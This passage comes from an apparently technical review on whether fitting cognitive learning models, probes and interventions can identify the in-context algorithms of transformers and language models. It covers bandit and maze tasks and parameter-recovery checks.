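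The students therefore contain the teachers' summaries of the past. The probes could not have recovered all eight numbers in the UCB state from the four choice probabilities alone. A probe of a delta-rule student would be less informative. With two arms, the log-odds of choosing A are $\beta(Q_A - Q_B)$, and the last step of a transformer computes its log-odds as a linear function of its final activity. Any student with the right choice probabilities must therefore encode the difference between the values linearly in that activity, however it computed the difference.

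The update check adds little to the state probe. The teacher's states obey the update rule by definition, so a probe that is accurate before and after a trial will return states that nearly obey it too. If the two decoding errors were independent, they would combine to about $0.006\sqrt{2} \approx 0.008$ for UCB and $0.011\sqrt{2} \approx 0.016$ for Q-learning, close to the measured errors of 0.008 and 0.017. The untrained networks also have a low update error, even though the probe finds nothing in them, probably because guesses near the average barely change from one step to the next.

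A student that recomputes the weighted sum at every choice would pass both checks. A probe would read 0.6, 0.48, 0.584 and 0.6672 at successive positions, and these numbers obey the delta rule exactly. It could even find a prediction error. Rearranging the delta rule gives

$$r_n - Q_{n-1} = \frac{r_n - Q_n}{1-\alpha}$$

so any activity that holds the latest payoff and the new value in linear form also holds the prediction error. In the example, $(1 - 0.6672)/0.8 = 0.416$, which is exactly the fourth payoff minus the third value. A researcher could report a prediction-error signal in a network that never used one to compute anything.

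The probes also don't show whether the student uses the decoded numbers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on behavior. How well a probe worked did not reliably predict how much removing the information changed behavior. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), one reason is that in a finite sample, even activity the network ignores will correlate slightly with the target by chance, and a probe can exploit this. Wu and colleagues write that their probes "do not identify a unique internal algorithm".

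### Which interventions would tell them apart?

To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change its internal activity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a well-known example involving a transformer trained on the moves of a board game. Researchers altered its internal activity so that a probe decoded a different board, without changing the input moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used its internal representation of the board.

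In a delta-rule student, the timing of the change is crucial. Raising the current value just before a choice should affect that choice in any network that uses the value, whether the network stored it or has just recomputed it. To test for storage, the researcher has to change an earlier value and look at a later choice. A second test blocks the attention from the latest position to an old payoff and leaves the processing at all the earlier positions alone. The table shows what the three methods predict for the value after the fourth payoff:

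| Intervention | Value carried from trial to trial | Weighted sum recomputed | Neighboring payoffs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Raise the value after the third payoff by 0.2 | 0.827 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Block attention to the first payoff | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.667 |

If the student carries its value forward, 80% of the increase in that value remains after the next update. If it recomputes the sum, the increase disappears, but blocking the first payoff removes that payoff's contribution and rescales the other weights. Neither change affects the merging network, because its last position gets the first payoff through a combined summary at the second position. Changing that summary would affect its choice.

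These predictions were derived for idealized networks. Researchers have blocked attention in agents that solve mazes, but Wu and colleagues report no interventions on the internal states of their distilled students.

A positive result would be more convincing than a null one. An edit can fail because it was made in the wrong layer, the network keeps a second copy of the value, or the probe found activity that the network ignores. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, probes with a penalty on large weights were largely reliable when selected by the effect of interventions. One safeguard is to first check that the edit changes the current choice by the expected amount, then apply it one trial earlier in every layer.

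Li and colleagues used a broader version of this test. They changed the first rearrangement in the input and then restored the original activity at all positions up to a chosen one, one layer at a time. Step-by-step tracking and merging make different predictions about which restorations bring back the original answer. The same test would work on a bandit student, with the first payoff in place of the first rearrangement. Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given mechanism must match the predicted pattern, but matching it doesn't prove that the model uses that mechanism.

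The researcher must also decide in advance which internal activity represents the value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear mappings between a brain and a model too permissive. Fixing the mapping on one set of histories and testing it on others would reduce the risk of finding a delta rule simply because the mapping was flexible enough.

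### Is the input–output rule enough?

A fitted model can reasonably be read as describing only how choices depend on past choices and payoffs. On that reading, the three methods are the same algorithm, in the sense in which Laskin and colleagues use the word, and it makes no sense to ask which of them the fit has found. Such a description is enough to predict a student's choices, estimate how much reward it will earn, or show that recent payoffs influence it more than old ones. A researcher can also use it to tell whether two agents would behave alike in the same bandit, without looking inside either.

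Matching the choices is not enough to support the claims that researchers often attach to these fits. Hayes and colleagues called their result a "mechanistic account" of how language models learn, and terms such as "value update" and "prediction error" describe steps in a calculation. In practice, trying to make a student less responsive to bad payoffs by suppressing its prediction errors would achieve nothing if the student didn't compute any.

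Mechanism also affects behavior when conditions differ from those in the data. Both kinds of model that Li and colleagues found were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and lost accuracy steeply beyond some length. But the models that only merged tended to generalize better overall, which a fit to ordinary runs would not have predicted.

Transformers also differ from people in when they use a payoff. Suppose an experimenter changes the first payoff in the written history from 1 to 0 after the fourth trial. Before the change, the delta rule perfectly fits both the student and a person who updates a remembered value after each payoff and never looks back at the record. After the change, the student's value falls from 0.6672 to 0.5648 if it processes the whole input again, even if it carries the value forward from one position to the next. The person's value stays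 at 0.6672.

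## Can a fit identify how a transformer solves planning tasks?

A choice in a bandit task affects only the next payoff, but a move in a maze also changes where the agent is, and the reward may be many moves away. Psychologists usually contrast two ways of solving tasks like the maze. Model-free learning stores a value for each action in each state and adjusts it using prediction errors, as Q-learning does. Model-based planning learns a map of where each action leads and searches it for a route to the reward when it has to choose. If a corridor is blocked, a planner that knows about the block takes another route at once, while a model-free learner keeps trying the old route until the stored values along it have fallen.

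### Estimating a weight from choices

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a widely used test called the two-step task. Seventeen people played 201 trials each. Each first choice led to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. The person then chose again in that state, and this second choice won money with a probability that drifted slowly.

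The informative trials are those on which a rare transition leads to a reward. A model-free learner credits the first choice and tends to repeat it. A planner tends to switch, because the other first choice leads to the rewarding state more often. Daw and colleagues gave each action a weighted average of the two values:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{planner}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a)$$

Suppose a reward raises the value of the second-stage state by 1, and the model-free learner raises the value of the chosen first action by the same amount. After a rare transition, the planner's value for the chosen action rises by 0.3 and its value for the other action rises by 0.7. The chosen action's lead therefore changes as follows:

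| Weight on planning ($w$) | Reward after a common transition | Reward after a rare transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.39 | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The middle row uses the median weight that Daw and colleagues estimated. They found that the mixture fitted the group's choices better than either component alone, and concluded that people use both strategies.

### A transformer that seems to plan

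In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used decision pretraining to train three-layer transformers on two kinds of maze. The context records a random walk through a new maze, and the walk has some built-in habits that imitate animal exploration. Each entry contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The last item in the input is the agent's current state, for which the transformer must predict the best action.

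One kind of maze is an open 5 × 5 grid with a reward on a hidden square. The other is a tree with up to 127 states on seven levels, where the reward is at the end of a branch and the agent can move to the parent, left child or right child, or stay. The training trees were missing random branches, but the test tree was complete. The transformer sees each state as a random list of ten numbers. These lists change with each new maze, so it cannot recognize places from training, but nearby states have similar lists, which gives it a hint about the layout.

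In new grids, the transformer earned nearly the maximum return once its context contained a single reward. When the context showed only a roundabout path to the goal, it still took a shortest path in more than 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random moves. It often crossed squares that were missing from the context. In the trees, it learned after a few rewards.

Fang and Rajan gave two Q-learners the same records and trained each until its values stopped changing. Both did worse than the transformer. In the trees, the one with a simple table of values matched the transformer when starting from states that the walk had visited before a reward, but did worse when starting from states visited only after the last reward. The record contains the actions that lead from the goal to such a state but not the actions that lead back, and the transformer seems to have learned which action undoes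 which.

The behaviour is not strong evidence of a search, although a psychologist might well call it planning. The transformer had learned in training what all the grids have in common, whereas the Q-learners started with no knowledge of mazes. A search limited to the recorded transitions could not have found a shortcut across unrecorded squares.

### Looking for values and routes inside the network

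To test the model-free account, Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to predict the current state's value from the transformer's activity. They defined this value as $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of moves to the goal and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The probes worked well in the grids, but they worked better when $d$ was the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves.

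The number of moves to the goal and the straight-line distance can differ a lot, because the agent cannot move diagonally. A square four columns from the goal in the same row is 4 moves away, and a square three columns and three rows away is 6 moves away. At $\gamma = 0.8$, their values are 0.41 and 0.26 when computed from moves, but 0.41 and 0.39 when computed from straight-line distance. The activity therefore seems to encode position in space, from which a probe can reconstruct something that resembles a value.

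In the trees, the probes were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide an agent that may start twelve steps away. But a linear probe can miss a value that the network encodes nonlinearly, and the reported probes tested for state values rather than the separate action values that a Q-learner stores.

A planner should need information about the states between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan first used an attribution method, which estimates how much each recorded transition contributes to the output. Transitions near the current state and near the goal mattered most, and those in between had little or no effect. This is weaker evidence against planning than it looks, because the method compares the real context with one that lacks the recorded actions, so it measures only the influence of those actions. To choose its first move, a planner needs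 to know which intermediate states connect, and it can learn this from the recorded pairs of states without the actions.

In their second test, they hid whole transitions by blocking attention from the current-state position to every transition involving one state on the route, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the loss. Blocking intermediate states made no difference in either kind of maze. This is better evidence that the transformer doesn't trace the route when it chooses, although blocking one layer could also make no difference to an agent that reads the same information in several layers.

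### Angles and tagged transitions

For the grids, Fang and Rajan infer a geometric strategy. The transformer first combines neighbouring transitions to place the states in a flat space. In the second layer, it computes the angle from the current state to the goal, then moves in that direction. If the goal is three columns to the right and one row up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right without needing to consider any square in between.

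Probes could read the position and the angle accurately by the second layer. Blocking attention in that layer to transitions near the current state or the goal harmed performance, but doing so in the first or third layer did not.

The tree strategy uses the fact that only the six states on the path from the root to the reward require a move to a child. Fang and Rajan propose that the transformer works backwards from the reward and tags the stored transitions that lie on this path. To choose a move, it checks whether any tagged transition involves the current state. If one does, it reads the correct move from that transition. Otherwise, it moves to the parent.

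They tested this by limiting what the current-state position could attend to in the last layer. The output was preserved when it could attend only to transitions involving the current state, and even when it could attend only to those of them that lay on the path, in either direction. Restricting attention to transitions off the path harmed the output. Probes could also detect the tag. Across the layers, their accuracy improved last for transitions at intermediate distances from the goal, as one would expect if the tags spread step by step.

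When Fang and Rajan removed all the rewards from the context, the transformer moved to the parent from every state except the root. Decision pretraining should teach this default. In a full tree, if the context rules nothing out, the goal is beneath a given state $k$ levels below the root with probability $1/2^k$. Three levels down, moving to the parent is therefore the best action in seven of eight cases.

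The tree strategy could reasonably be called planning in advance. The transformer only looks something up when it makes a choice, but the tags depend on how states connect along the whole path. Fang and Rajan's claim that the transformer is neither model-free nor model-based relies on defining planning as a search at decision time.

Several tests support the two strategies, but they are still hypotheses, and one consequence of the tree strategy still needs checking. Attention only covers earlier tokens, so a stored transition can carry a tag only if the agent had already found the reward by the time of that transition. If the context ended at the first reward, only the last transition could have a tag, and an agent that relied on tags alone could not find its way down from the root.

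For each kind of maze, Fang and Rajan trained networks from five random starting points, each with two settings of a training option, but their main analysis covers only the network with the best validation score. A six-layer version gave similar attribution results in the trees, as did a version whose state codes gave no hint about the layout. But Li and colleagues found that the order of the training data alone can change a transformer's method, so the unselected networks might have solved the mazes differently. The contexts were also recorded in advance, so the results don't show how such a transformer would explore.

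### What a two-way fit would report

Fang and Rajan did not fit the weighted model to their transformers' choices, so the following is a prediction for ideal agents that use the inferred strategies.

In a tree, only one route from each state to the goal never doubles back. It climbs until it meets the path from the root to the goal, then follows that path down. Once the goal is known and the tags are complete, an agent that moves to the parent until it finds a tag and then follows the tags takes this route, so it makes the same choice as a perfect planner in every state.

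The fitted weight depends on how the agent behaves where the two candidates differ. Let $\Delta$ be the planner's value for the best action minus its value for some alternative. If the Q-learner has had enough experience to learn the same values, the log-odds of the best action over that alternative are $\beta\Delta$, whatever the weight $w$. In a state visited only after the last reward, the Q-learner's values are all zero and the log-odds are $\beta w\Delta$. For equal $\Delta$, the second log-odds are $w$ times the first.

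An agent that uses tags and a default is equally reliable in both kinds of state, so the fit gives $w = 1$. A researcher would conclude that the agent plans and does not rely on stored values, although it does not search when it chooses. If the agent were slightly less reliable in the second kind of state, with log-odds of 2.4 instead of 3, the fit would give $w = 0.8$. The researcher would then conclude that the agent mixes planning and habit, even though it uses neither.

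The planner would also fit better than the Q-learner in the grids. With the goal three columns right and one row up, moving right and moving up both begin a shortest path, so a nearly deterministic planner gives each a probability of 0.5. An agent that follows the angle always moves right, so the planner's loss on that move is 0.69 nats. On a square missing from the record, the Q-learner gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 nats. Ranking the two models by score would again hide how poorly the planner fits.

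Other mazes could separate the strategies. If a wall stood between the agent and the goal, a planner would go around it, while an agent that only followed the angle would walk into it. If a passage connected two branches of the tree, a planner would use it when that route was shorter, while an agent that didn't plan would still move towards the root. However, a transformer trained without walls or passages might fail only because they are unfamiliar, and one trained with them might learn a different strategy.

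Comparing more than two candidate models changed the conclusion in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 18 people and 9 rats had to find a hidden goal in a maze whose barriers changed every ten trials. The planner's log-likelihood was higher than the model-free learner's by 1,373 nats for the people and 617 for the rats, so comparing only those two models would have favored planning in both species.

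But they had a third candidate, the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each other state and combines this with the rewards. It fit better than the planner, by 538 nats for the people and 225 for the rats. It might also fit Fang and Rajan's grid transformer well, since an agent can use such a stored map to reach a goal without a search. In that case, adding it to the list of candidates would lead to a different wrong identification.

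### Earlier agents that looked like planners

Fang and Rajan contrast their result with earlier work that inferred planning from the behaviour of trained networks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. One second-stage state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities did not change within an episode. With its weights fixed, the network tended to switch its first-stage choice after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a planner would.

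Their interpretation was more cautious than Fang and Rajan's summary suggests. They pointed out that a model-free system with a suitable description of the situation could make the same choices, and wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

The alternative they had in mind comes from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015). The paper's "latent-state" agent estimates which second-stage state is currently the good one and has a fixed first action for each state. In the network's task, a single reward in one state makes that state nine times as likely as the other to be the good one. The agent then takes the action that usually leads there, even if it has just reached that state by the other action. It never evaluates where its actions lead. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) gives a related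 explanation of the network's behaviour, in which the network's activity represents beliefs about the current task.

Akam and colleagues also fitted several models to simulated choices in a simplified two-step task. The planner fitted the latent-state agent's choices better than either of two model-free learners did, but the latent-state model fitted them better still. The comparison therefore identified the agent's strategy correctly only when the latent-state model was among the candidates.

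In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) fit a weighted model to a trained network to determine which algorithms it had learned. Their recurrent network had an added memory for past episodes, and a cue sometimes indicated which past episode was relevant. The fitted model combined four sets of values: model-free and model-based values for the previous episode, and both kinds for the cued episode. The researchers concluded that the network used model-based control based on both episodes, and model-free control based on the previous episode.

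The task suited a latent-state rule because one second-stage state was rewarded with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and these probabilities had a 10% chance of swapping on each episode. None of the four components was such a rule, so the fitted weights are weak evidence of planning. Changing the task would help more than collecting more choices. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so no fixed rule from the rewarding state to the first action keeps working.

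The opposite error also occurs. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) showed that agents that only plan can look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning if they misunderstand the task. When people received more detailed instructions, their choices became mainly model-based. An intermediate weight, such as the 0.39 in the original experiment, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two systems are competing.

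Fang and Rajan acknowledge that training in other settings may produce more typical planning. Their own tasks did little to encourage it, because an angle is enough in an open grid and a default move is right almost everywhere in a tree. Mazes with loops, dead ends, and connections that change between tasks would make these shortcuts less useful, so they would be a fairer test of whether a transformer learns to search.

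## How far do the results carry over to pretrained language models?

Pretrained language models have no known in-context algorithm to compare a fit with, so researchers have to use simulated agents to check it. The studies below differ in how much they did this. Newer models have replaced most of the models they tested, so their estimates are more useful for testing the method than for describing current systems.

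### Published fits and their checks

Hayes and colleagues asked whether language models judge a payoff by its size or by how it compares with the alternative. Slot machines appeared in fixed groups, usually pairs, and the prompt reported the payoffs of every machine in the group after each choice. After 48 to 60 such trials, the models chose between machines from all the groups without feedback. The fitted equations gave each payoff the value

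$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

where $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's position between the lowest and highest payoffs so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position between the lowest and highest on that trial. The eight candidates either fixed $\omega$ at 0 or estimated it, and had one or two learning rates and one or two inverse temperatures.

In one task, the machines in one pair paid \$15 and \$18 on average, those in another paid \$27 and \$30, and the best machine overall paid \$36. On a scale from 15 to 36, the \$18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and the \$27 machine 0.57, but their relative values are close to 1 and 0. A learner therefore prefers the \$18 machine to the \$27 machine when $\omega$ exceeds 0.3. Across all tasks and models, the average estimate of $\omega$ was 0.13 with a neutral prompt and 0.26 with a prompt that spelled out which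 machine had paid more.

BIC usually favored candidates with relative values, but Hayes and colleagues did not report a recovery check. Their results suggest that one would matter, because a candidate with purely absolute values and two learning rates also reproduced part of the bias. It did so by tending to repeat choices of the machine that usually won its pair. A recovery check would simulate choices from this candidate and count how often BIC wrongly favors a candidate with relative values.

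Zhang and colleagues checked recovery using both their own model and standard bandit algorithms. They compared people and language models on a two-armed task whose average payoffs stay fixed for 10 rounds and a four-armed task whose average payoffs drift over 300 rounds. The table gives the fitted bonus for uncertain arms, which they interpret as directed exploration.

| Agent | Two fixed arms | Four drifting arms |
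|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | −0.22 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, written reasoning | 2.55 | −3.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, immediate answer | −0.11 | −6.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written reasoning | 1.67 | −2.76 |
| UCB | 1.40 | −9.98 |

They conclude that written reasoning increases directed exploration, but that the models still fail to explore effectively when payoffs drift. But UCB adds a bonus for rarely tried arms, and in the drifting task the fit gave UCB a more negative estimate of directed exploration than any language model in the table.

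A likely reason is that the fitted model and UCB measure uncertainty differently. The fitted model assumes that payoffs drift, so its uncertainty about a neglected arm roughly quadruples over 50 trials. UCB assumes that payoffs are fixed, and its bonus for the same arm grows by only about 4% between trials 100 and 150. UCB therefore keeps neglecting arms that are highly uncertain under the fitted model, and the fit can account for this only with a negative bonus. The language models' negative estimates may likewise mean that they treat the payoffs as fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation because both UCB and the language models committed too strongly to some arms early on. Their finding that people had the lowest regret in this task doesn't depend on the fit.

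The parameter-recovery study used 100 simulated participants in the drifting task, with parameters set near the human estimates and an average uncertainty bonus of about 0.9. It therefore doesn't show whether the fit can recover uncertainty bonuses between −3 and −10, where most of the language models' estimates fell.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, used a task that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some may be unavailable, and then names the biased one. They fitted a single model, without rivals, to 46 people and 30 language models. It accumulates evidence $h$ for each button and uses it to choose:

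$$h_t = (1-m)\,h_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad P(k) \propto b_k\, e^{\kappa h_t(k)}$$

Here $e_t$ is the new evidence, $m$ is a memory parameter, $\kappa$ sets how strongly evidence affects choice, and $b_k$ is a bias toward button $k$. A fourth parameter describes how well the agent avoids unavailable buttons. A positive $m$ means the agent forgets, and a negative $m$ means early evidence counts more than late evidence. The model has separate values of $\kappa$ and $b$ for pressing buttons and for the final answer.

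They conclude that longer reasoning makes the models accumulate evidence more accurately and act on it more decisively. For gpt-oss-20b, for example, $m$ rose from −0.40 to 0.02 with longer reasoning, and the final $\kappa$ rose from 0.026 to 1.82, compared with a final $\kappa$ of 1.18 for people. They interpret a final $\kappa$ near 0 as random choice, but whether the choices are random also depends on $m$. The first observation in a game of $n$ rounds affects the final choice with weight $\kappa(1-m)^{n-1}$. In a 15-round game, this weight is about 2.9 in the fit with little reasoning and 1.4 in the fit with more. The fit with little reasoning therefore describes an agent that chooses almost at random in short games but relies heavily on its first observations in long ones.

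For seven of the language models, both values of $\kappa$ round to 0.000. Evidence has almost no effect on these models' predicted choices, so the choices contain almost no information about memory. The estimates of $m$ for these models still range from −0.32 to 1.00, and six of them are above 0.97. Guiomar and colleagues interpret large values of $m$ in poorly performing models as signs of forgetful or stubborn accumulation, but the data cannot support that interpretation for these seven.

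They checked the fits by simulating the fitted model, which reproduced each agent's success rate and invalid choices well. This shows that the estimated parameters can produce the behavior, but not that other values couldn't. They did not report a parameter-recovery study, although one of their fits is close to one. Their reference agent used a trained network to choose which buttons to press, then named the button with the highest posterior probability. The correct parameters for its final choice are $m = 0$, an unlimited $\kappa$ and equal biases of 0.25. The fit gave $m = -0.016$, $\kappa = 9.97$ and biases between 0.22 and 0.28. This is encouraging, but memory is easiest to estimate in an agent that responds so strongly to evidence.

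### What separates a language model from a small student

A language model's training text covers slot machines, casinos and probably bandit experiments, so the model may start a task already expecting certain payoffs. A fit that assumes the wrong starting values can then wrongly find different learning rates for wins and losses. Suppose a delta-rule learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and initially expects 0.1 from each of two arms. A first payoff of 1 puts the chosen arm 0.18 ahead, and a first payoff of 0 puts it 0.02 behind. A fit with the correct inverse temperature but starting values of 0.5 needs a learning rate of 0.36 to match the first case and 0.04 to match the second, so the learner would seem to learn nine times faster from wins than from losses. With a small student, the researcher chooses the training tasks and so knows what payoffs the student should expect.

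The wording of the prompt also affects the results. The prompt that roughly doubled Hayes and colleagues' estimate of $\omega$ contained the same payoffs as the neutral one. In a further experiment with the pretrained model Gemma-7B, relative values predicted the activity of under 4% of final-layer units with the neutral prompt and 72% with a prompt that made explicit comparisons. The fitted parameters therefore describe a model together with a prompt, and one set of weights may use several in-context algorithms. Labels and their order also affect choices. Hayes and colleagues' average estimate implies that a language model picks the first of two equally valued machines 76% of the time.

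When a model reasons in writing before it chooses, the probability of a choice is an average over all the texts $z$ that it might write:

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, z)$$

The answer's probability after one reasoning text is conditional on that text, so the researcher has to sample many texts to estimate the overall probability of the answer. The model might compare averages in some texts and recommend switching after a loss in others, in which case its choices would come from a mixture of rules. If the prompt contains only past choices and payoffs, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the rule could change on every trial. Written reasoning also avoids the limit that a network's depth places on step-by-step updating.

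Sampling temperature divides the log-odds of the possible answers. For a model that answers immediately, halving the temperature should therefore double the fitted inverse temperature and leave the learning rate unchanged. However, Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in any fitted parameter when they varied the temperature. One explanation is that the answer probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, in which case most of the apparent randomness comes from factors the equation leaves out.

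The last difference is that pretrained language models were not trained to run a known algorithm. The researcher can therefore rank the candidates by their predictions but cannot check whether the best one is the right algorithm.

### Language models trained toward a known algorithm

Fine-tuning can give a pretrained model a known algorithm to imitate. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from histories written as text. The paper tested the model on 16 kinds of bandit with 5 or 20 arms, and measured how often each agent earned significantly more reward than each of the others.

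| Agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB, full history | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB, summarized history | 28.3% |
| UCB | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning on full histories helped a lot, but an exact copy of UCB would have had about the same win rate as UCB. Regret also grew more slowly after fine-tuning. Neither win rate nor regret measures how often the model made the same choice as UCB on a given history.

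UCB needs only each arm's average payoff and number of tries, along with the trial number, so a model that had learned UCB's rule should do at least as well with a summarized history as with the full list. This model did much worse with the summary. Its win rate also depended on the training data, at 65.6% after training on a hard bandit and 54.5% after training on an easy one. If UCB fitted such a model poorly, that might be because the model had never learned UCB.

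Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a text version of their tool-selection task. The prompt listed every probability and cost, used invented words for the targets and tools, and gave each action a one-token label. The model chose without writing any reasoning, so one forward pass gave its exact choice probabilities.

One group of models learned from the final outcome, another from scores for immediate progress, and a third from the choice probabilities of the full Bayesian planner. Wu and colleagues then tested all three groups on the training wording, on eight unseen families of paraphrases, and with the tool descriptions shuffled so that they no longer matched the tools. The table gives the models' average total variation distances from the full planner and from the one-step rule.

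| Training | Wording | Full planner | One-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Training | 0.131 | 0.191 |
| | Paraphrased | 0.178 | 0.245 |
| | Shuffled descriptions | 0.674 | 0.698 |
| Immediate progress | Training | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| | Paraphrased | 0.277 | 0.153 |
| | Shuffled descriptions | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| Planner's choices | Training | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| | Paraphrased | 0.104 | 0.143 |
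| | Shuffled descriptions | 0.676 | 0.689 |

The nearest candidate stayed the same when the wording changed, and the contrast between outcome and progress training matched the one in the small transformers. Distances were large after shuffling, as we'd expect if the model relies on the descriptions, because shuffling made them wrong. This is evidence against a fixed tendency to choose certain labels.

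The language models match their nearest candidates less closely than the small transformers did, which were 0.043 away after outcome training and 0.047 away after progress training. By the triangle inequality, the planner and the one-step rule are at most 0.082 + 0.127 = 0.209 apart on the text histories. The outcome-trained and progress-trained language models are both more than half that distance from their nearest candidate, so neither meets the condition that guarantees a unique nearest candidate. The measured ranking still holds for these histories.

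The models trained on the planner's choices come closest here to a recovery test, because their target is known exactly. They were 0.082 from the full planner and 0.089 from a planner that looks only two calls ahead. A researcher who didn't know how they had been trained would have little basis for choosing the full planner. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the full planner was closer in each of the five training runs.

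### Does a result on small students transfer?

Some failures would occur with any agent because they come from the equations or the task. The mirrored bandit, for example, hides differences between high learning rates whether the learner is a person, a program or a language model. If a fit misidentifies a perfect copy of UCB in a given task, it would also misidentify a language model that made the same choices.

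Fitting failures caused by a particular network are less general, because a larger model may not share a small student's short context, limited depth or copying errors. Researchers therefore need to know why fitting failed before applying the result to language models.

If fitting fails even on students that closely match their teachers, we can no longer assume it succeeds on a language model. It might still succeed, because language models learn from human writing and may therefore resemble people, for whom psychologists designed these equations. But that resemblance needs its own evidence, and Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. In the drifting task, their fitted model showed large differences between people and language models, and it misdescribed UCB.

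Success on students would be limited evidence about a pretrained language model, because the researcher put the students' algorithms on the list of candidates, while the language model's algorithm may not be on it. Suppose model comparison picks the right algorithm for 95% of students, and there is a 50% chance that the list includes the language model's algorithm. Even if the comparison works as well on the language model as on the students, it has at most about a 48% chance of picking the right algorithm. Testing more students can raise confidence in the 95% figure, but it can't show whether the list includes the language model's algorithm.

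There is also evidence that the results partly carry over. Wu and colleagues found the same effect of training in small transformers and in Qwen, despite the change from symbols to text. This supports using small students to find out which differences a comparison can detect, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model uses any of the candidate algorithms before fine-tuning.

### A recovery test for a language-model study

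A study could start by simulating every candidate at the parameter values estimated for the language model, with the same number of trials and the same fitting procedure. For Zhang and colleagues, this would mean simulating agents with uncertainty bonuses of −3 and −10. For Guiomar and colleagues, it would show which values of $m$ can be identified from the choices when $\kappa$ is close to 0.

The next step is to fit the cognitive models to agents outside the list, such as UCB, Thompson sampling, a Bayesian averager, and an agent that only repeats choices and prefers certain labels. The study should report the estimates for these agents beside those for the language model. If an agent that lacks a process gets the same estimate as the language model, that estimate is not evidence that the language model uses the process.

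The researcher could also fine-tune copies of an open-weight language model, each on a different known algorithm, with the main experiment's prompts. The researcher would measure how closely each copy follows its algorithm, and then a colleague who doesn't know which algorithm each copy learned would fit the candidate models. Wu and colleagues showed that the training and measurement are feasible for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A fine-tuned copy may work differently from the original model, but this test includes the effects of text, labels and tokenization that hand-written agents leave out.

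Every estimate should come from several prompt wordings and label orders, and its uncertainty should include the variation between them. In Hayes and colleagues' study, the change in $\omega$ between two prompts was as large as the estimate from the neutral prompt.

Finally, the researcher can test a fitted rule on histories designed to reveal whether it is wrong, even when the language model reasons before choosing. In the earlier example, reversing the order of arm A's payoffs lowered a delta rule's probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.47 but left Thompson sampling's unchanged. With about 75 independent answers to each history, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the delta rule's difference nine times out of ten. If the fitted delta rule predicts such a difference and the language model shows none, the rule is wrong, even if it predicted the original choices well.
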